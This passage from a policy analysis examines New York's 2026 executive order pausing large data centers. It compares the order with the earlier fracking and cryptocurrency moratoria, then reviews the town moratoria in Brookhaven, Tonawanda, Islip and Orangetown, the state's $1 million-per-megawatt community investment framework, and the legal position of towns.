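- December 2010: Paterson vetoes a bill that would have suspended new fracking permits until May 2011. He issues Executive Order 41, which tells DEC to revise its draft and withhold permits for high-volume fracking in horizontal wells until the study is final.
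- Summer 2011: DEC revises the study, and in September it proposes regulations.
- December 2014: The state Health Department recommends against fracking, and Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announces that it will prohibit the practice.
- June 2015: DEC issues its findings and formally bans high-volume fracking.
- April 2020: Cuomo signs a statutory ban as part of the state budget.

The editorial's dates are mostly right, but it omits important steps. It correctly dates the health recommendation to 2014 and the ban to 2015, then says that a ban signed by Cuomo later codified the recommendation, without giving a date. Readers could easily assume that Cuomo signed it in 2015. DEC imposed the 2015 ban administratively, and the statute came almost five years later. The editorial also understates how long the temporary phase lasted, because it starts in 2011. Nearly seven years passed between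 Paterson's instruction and DEC's ban.

Paterson's order is a closer precedent for Hochul's than any town moratorium. Both governors received a moratorium bill from the legislature and issued a narrower order that tied the pause to an environmental study with no guaranteed finish date. Paterson vetoed his bill, but Hochul had not decided on hers by early December.

Companies also had little success in forcing the state to finish its fracking review. A landowners' group and the trustee of a bankrupt gas company sued over the delay, but a state judge dismissed their cases in 2014 for lack of standing. By contrast, developers have won several suits over stalled town moratoria. If the data center study is delayed, the fracking cases suggest that a court may not give developers quick relief. However, a company with its own application on hold would have a better claim to standing than a landowner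 who hoped to lease land for drilling.

The parallel with fracking is weaker when it comes to a complete ban. Every fracking well needed a drilling permit from DEC, so the agency could stop the industry by refusing one type of permit. DEC has no such permit for data centers, and a few projects might not need its air or water permits either. A complete ban on large data centers would therefore probably require a new statute.

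New York also already has more than 130 data centers, according to Foley & Lardner, whereas high-volume fracking never started in the state. The order directs DPS to set up a working group on connecting data centers to the grid and to consider how to make them pay for upgrades. Agencies would have little reason to do that work if Hochul planned to ban the industry. But drilling companies could have reasoned the same way in 2011, when DEC was writing detailed rules for wells it never allowed. The editors were right to treat Hochul's stated intentions as subject to change.

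### The cryptocurrency moratorium

Hochul used a different legal route in November 2022, when she signed a two-year moratorium on certain air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supply electricity directly to cryptocurrency mines. It applied to mines that use "proof of work", an electricity-intensive method in which computers compete to solve puzzles. Mines that bought their power from the grid were unaffected.

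The legislature had passed that moratorium, so it did not raise the question of whether a governor could impose one alone. The statute also required DEC to study the industry's environmental effects, but the pause did not depend on the study. The pause lasted a fixed two years, ending in November 2024, so companies waiting for a permit knew from the start how long they would have to wait.

The cryptocurrency law was closer to a town moratorium than Hochul's data center order is, because elected legislators voted on it and it had a fixed end date. But the legislature passed that bill in early June 2022, and Hochul signed it more than five months later, whereas she could impose the data center pause on the day she announced it.

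## Town moratoria after the order

At least seven New York towns adopted data center moratoria on or after the day Hochul signed the order. York voted that evening, and Brookhaven, Tonawanda, Islip, Orangetown, East Greenbush and Carroll followed in later months. They would have had little reason to do so if the order already had the same effect as a town moratorium.

The table leaves out York and Carroll. A dash means the detail is unknown.

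| Town (county) | Vote in 2026 | Length | Coverage | Project behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven (Suffolk) | 16 July, 6–0 | 18 months, to January 2028 | AI data centers; any size limit unknown | Yaphank, 176.6 MW |
| Tonawanda (Erie) | 3 August, unanimous | One year | 20 MW and above | Tonawanda Coke site, 300 MW |
| Islip (Suffolk) | 11 August, unanimous | 18 months, to 28 February 2028 | Any size | None |
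| Orangetown (Rockland) | 25 August | Six months | New applications for data centers and battery storage | DataBank expansion, which is exempt |
| East Greenbush (Rensselaer) | After 14 July | Six months, as proposed | — | — |

It is unclear whether Lockport, Cicero, Cambria, Endicott and Enfield adopted the moratoria they were considering in the summer. Lansing's disputed ban of 18 November is the most recent local vote in the record.

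### Brookhaven and Tonawanda

Brookhaven officials called for a moratorium in May, after the owner of a warehouse complex in Yaphank proposed a 176.6 MW data center there. The town board approved an 18-month moratorium on 16 July, after a five-and-a-half-hour hearing. About 300 people attended and more than 60 spoke, almost all in favor, according to *Brookhaven Town OKs 18-month AI data center moratorium* (MacGowan, 2026). Speakers worried about noise, environmental damage and higher electricity rates. The town said it needed time to study data centers and update its code, and officials listed a permanent ban as one option.

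The 176.6 MW Yaphank data center would fill 549,000 square feet of vacant space in three existing buildings. The owner, Wildflower, has declined to name the tenant. Wildflower says the project would use a closed-loop water system and cost ratepayers nothing. Its lawyer, J. Timothy Shea, told the board that Stony Brook University and Brookhaven National Laboratory already had data centers nearby, and that no one had reported harm from the one at the laboratory. Both are smaller than the Yaphank project, so they are weak evidence of how it would affect the neighborhood.

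The order covers a project of that size only if it needs a discretionary DEC permit. Converting warehouses disturbs little land and closed-loop cooling uses little water, so the backup generators might be the only part that requires one. The town moratorium doesn't depend on DEC permits, which gave Brookhaven a practical reason to go ahead with it two days after Hochul's order.

Tonawanda is better evidence that the state and town moratoria serve different purposes. In June its supervisor, John Flynn, expected that a state moratorium would make a town one unnecessary. Less than three weeks after the order, the town board unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium anyway, according to WKBW's *Town of Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026). The board's full reasons are unknown. The official who said the town's law "mimics" the order was right about its general purpose,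 but the law's 20 MW size limit matches the June bill's, not the order's.

The 300 MW Tonawanda Coke project exceeds both limits, so a lower threshold made no difference to it. The board may have wanted protection in case the state pause ended early or did not cover the project. It may also have wanted to satisfy the residents who had packed the June meeting, and the governor had by then made moratoria easier to vote for.

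### Islip

On the day Hochul signed the order, Islip's board voted 4–1 to hold a hearing on its own proposed moratorium. Supervisor Angie Carpenter, who voted against, said she had been advised that the moratorium "doesn't really comply with town code or New York State code", but she did not elaborate, Kmack reported. The order does not explain her objection, since it does not affect local approvals. Four weeks later, the board approved the moratorium unanimously.

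Islip had no data centers operating or in development, according to *Islip Town Board sets 18-month ban on new data centers in community* (Kmack, 2026). The town code did not define "data center," so the new law added a definition. According to the July resolution, data centers could use 10 to 50 times as much energy per unit of floor space as a typical commercial building. The resolution also proposed rules on noise, appearance, heat, water and energy.

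Another aim of the resolution was to "promote safe, secure, and efficient facility operation," which suggests that the board expected to allow some data centers eventually. That would help Islip answer the charge that its moratorium is a disguised ban. The statewide order did not supply the zoning rules the town lacked, and it would not have stopped a 40 MW project from arriving before those rules were ready.

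### Orangetown and the 50 MW line

Orangetown's moratorium covers new applications for data centers and battery storage. Supporters worried about emissions, water use and the effect on Lake Tappan and nearby wildlife, according to *Orangetown Board approves moratorium on new data center applications* (Gillis, 2026). Many wanted to stop DataBank's planned expansion, but the town's moratorium does not apply to it, and the company says the state order does not either.

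DataBank's attorney, Lino Sciarretta, told the Rockland County Business Journal that the second phase would use 15 MW and that both phases together would stay below 50 MW. The order counts the whole site, so the combined figure determines whether it applies. If he is right, the order does not cover the site, and it makes no difference whether DEC considered the company's application complete by 14 July. Another published figure for the expansion is 60 MW, which would bring the site under the order. The planning board should ask DataBank to document the site's maximum demand.

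As Garvey reported in June, Orangetown planned to exempt pending applications, although it could have frozen them as York did. That choice reduced the risk of a lawsuit from DataBank, but it meant the moratorium did not cover the project residents were protesting.

Environmental review is delaying DataBank instead. In early July, before the state order, the planning board voted unanimously to require a full environmental impact statement. The statement could take six months to a year, according to Gillis, so the town's six-month moratorium may expire first. The planning board can use the statement to impose conditions on the expansion, which it could not do through a moratorium.

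Orangetown is an example of a wider gap in the order. Laura Shindell of Food & Water Watch said on the day of the signing that the order excluded smaller data centers that had drawn local opposition, according to *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* (Hughes and Chayes, 2026). The same article noted that the 50 MW threshold captures most of the data center proposals in NYISO's queue. But many small projects don't have to enter the queue, so it undercounts them.

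Signing the June bill would narrow the gap but not close it. The bill's moratorium applies only to data centers of 20 MW or more, so a new 15 MW data center would still depend entirely on local rules.

### Portland

Residents of Portland, in Chautauqua County, faced a possible data center on the former Sugar Hills Golf Course. They expressed relief when Hochul announced the state pause, according to *'An important first step'* (Beam, 2026). It is unclear whether Portland had its own moratorium. If it did not, residents were relying on the state to stop the project.

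Their relief may be premature. The size of the possible project is unknown, so the order may not cover it, and a developer could still seek any local approvals the project needed. By contrast, Carroll's board, in the same county, has halted local applications while residents work on new laws.

### Who has local control?

Hochul and her critics both claimed to be defending local control. At Babylon Town Hall on Long Island on 22 July, she said of data centers that "nothing goes anywhere unless the locality wants it", as quoted in *Gov. Hochul touts data center pause as local control* (Harrington, 2026). A week earlier, Justin Wilcox, head of the pro-growth group Upstate United, had said that a statewide moratorium "strips away local control", as quoted in *Hochul's Halt of Data Center Construction in New York*, a Washington Free Beacon article hostile to the order.

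Wilcox has a point that the state pause can stall a large data center that a town wants and has approved, and that the developer may choose another state. But local approval did not replace a DEC permit before the order either. Towns also remain fully free to accept or reject projects below 50 MW.

Hochul's claim is mostly accurate for towns that want to refuse data centers, although the order did not give them that power. It is too broad where a town's zoning already allows a data center, as Lansing's zoning board decided in TeraWulf's case. Town zoning also does not apply to the data centers on state and federal land that Wildflower's lawyer mentioned.

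Other critics called Hochul selective. Doug Augenthaler, a board member of a Long Island business association, told Harrington that "local control is local control" and that Hochul favored it only when it suited her policies. He opposes Propel NY, a 90-mile power line that the state supports, as do three school districts and the village of Sea Cliff. Jerry Larsen, the mayor of East Hampton Village, wanted the data center protections to apply to battery storage, after tests found a toxic chemical in wells near a battery plant that had caught fire in 2023.

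Hochul replied that large battery projects needed individual review and that hyperscale data centers differed from Propel because they were large private enterprises. Private ownership does not explain her position well, since private companies also build wind farms, and the state can override local limits on those. Her policies are more consistent if projects are distinguished by their effect on the electricity supply. She gives communities a veto over projects that would use a great deal of power and less say over some that would supply or carry it. A governor worried about a power shortage can defend that policy, but not as a general principle of local control.

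### The Community Investment Framework

The order gave towns a new basis for negotiating with developers. On 15 September, Empire State Development published its Community Investment Framework, which recommends that local governments seek at least $1 million from a developer for every megawatt of utility demand, according to *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers* (Ward, 2026). That would be about $177 million for the Yaphank project and $300 million for the Tonawanda project. The agency's president, Hope Knight, said data centers "are not major local job generators", so host communities should look for other benefits.

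A town could ask for money for roads, water and sewer systems, housing, job training, schools, child care and broadband. The framework also encourages developers to deal with noise, lighting, water use and building design. According to BKReader's *New York Unveils Data Center Investment Framework*, it advises towns negotiating with developers to set priorities before talks begin, involve residents, write down clear commitments and require further payments if the data center expands. It also tells towns to plan for maintenance costs and the possible abandonment of a site, according to *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million* (Morales, 2026).

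None of this binds a town or a developer. BKReader calls the framework voluntary, and the governor's office described it as guidance for negotiations in the release carried by WLEA. When the state issued an outline in July, the law firm Hodgson Russ could not tell whether it would become part of state regulations. The firm also said in *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026) that the sums were well above those in typical host community agreements. The June bill, by contrast, would require large data centers to fund local benefits.

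A town's bargaining power therefore depends on what it can refuse, and is strongest when the developer needs a zoning change. If the project needs only site plan approval, a payment for child care would be hard to justify as a condition of approval. Federal constitutional law also requires any payment demanded for a land use permit to be roughly proportional to the project's impact. A flat rate per megawatt is not based on local impacts, so towns are safer using it as a starting point for negotiating a voluntary agreement.

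The watchdog group Reinvent Albany had a different objection, warning in *Recommendations for ESD's Community Investment Framework for Governor's Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that such agreements often become "pay-offs" that win over local officials and residents without reducing the harm a project causes. It wanted the money spent on the electricity grid, wastewater plants and other infrastructure that data centers strain, and opposed spending it on child care and school programs, which the published framework still includes.

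Reinvent Albany also argued that subsidized companies can hand back public money and call it a community benefit. The developer of the Genesee County project, for example, has been offered $1.46 billion in tax subsidies, and the state's formula would produce that much only for a data center of 1,460 MW. In Rockland County, which includes Orangetown, public agencies have given data center companies, including DataBank, at least $321 million since 2013, according to *NY subsidies for Rockland County data centers top $320M, report says* (Khalifeh, 2026). The data centers created 298 full-time equivalent jobs, or about $1.08 million in subsidies per job. A town that compares only the offered payment with the expected nuisance would overlook these subsidies.

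The statewide total is also easy to exaggerate. Morales's article says the proposal could bring towns more than $9 billion. At the recommended minimum, raising that much would take over 9,000 MW of data centers, about three times the most NYISO expects from all large users in its queue by 2040.

Lysander had already begun working out its own terms for a developer. The Town of Lysander's *Community Benefits Agreement Suggestions from the committee members* (2026) proposes that the developer pay for all infrastructure upgrades and for any increase in the cost of buying energy or water. It also proposes sizing new water, sewer and broadband lines to serve nearby residents who lack them. These requests relate more closely to a data center's effects than a flat payment does. They are also evidence that people in Lysander were using the moratorium to prepare for a possible project, though the list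 does not bind the town board.

### Does the state pause weaken a town's legal case?

The state pause gives developers an argument based on the Binghamton fracking ruling. A town that claimed an emergency over a single 300 MW project would have trouble explaining why it needed immediate protection while DEC had the permits on hold.

The argument is much weaker against a moratorium adopted for zoning purposes. Brookhaven, Islip and Orangetown all said they needed time to study data centers or write rules. The state study will not determine which districts may host data centers or how far they must be from houses. Local reviews can continue during the state pause, so without a moratorium a developer could get site plan approval under the old code and start work soon after DEC issued its permits. Islip has an especially strong case because its law also covers projects the state has not paused.

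Under the zoning test, a moratorium must be reasonably designed to give the town time to plan, but the town doesn't have to show that it had no other way to protect itself. A moratorium can therefore meet the test even if the town had time to write its rules without freezing applications. Developers could reasonably argue that towns do have that time with the largest projects, since a company waiting for DEC is unlikely to build enough to gain a vested right.

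The state study may help justify a longer moratorium. The moratoria in Brookhaven and Islip end in early 2028, at least five months after Hochul's July 2027 target for the study, so both towns could use the findings in their new codes. Tonawanda's ends only about three weeks after the target, and Orangetown's will probably expire before it, in February 2027. Towns still have to do their own work in the meantime. A board that wrote nothing for a year because it was waiting for the state would resemble Gardiner's, whose moratorium failed in court for lack of progress.

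Officials' statements could matter as much as the order. "I wish we could ban them tonight, [but] we have to follow the law," Brookhaven councilwoman Karen Dunne Kesnig said at the July hearing, according to MacGowan. Wildflower could cite the first half of that sentence as evidence that the board had already made up its mind. The town could cite the second half in its defense, along with the code revisions if it completes them.

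It is unclear whether any developer has sued over these moratoria. The four-month period for challenging how a town adopted its law, counted from the vote, has ended for Brookhaven and Tonawanda and runs until 11 December for Islip and 25 December for Orangetown. Developers can still challenge the substance of the laws. Wildflower would have a strong claim to standing because it owns a site and has a specific project for it.
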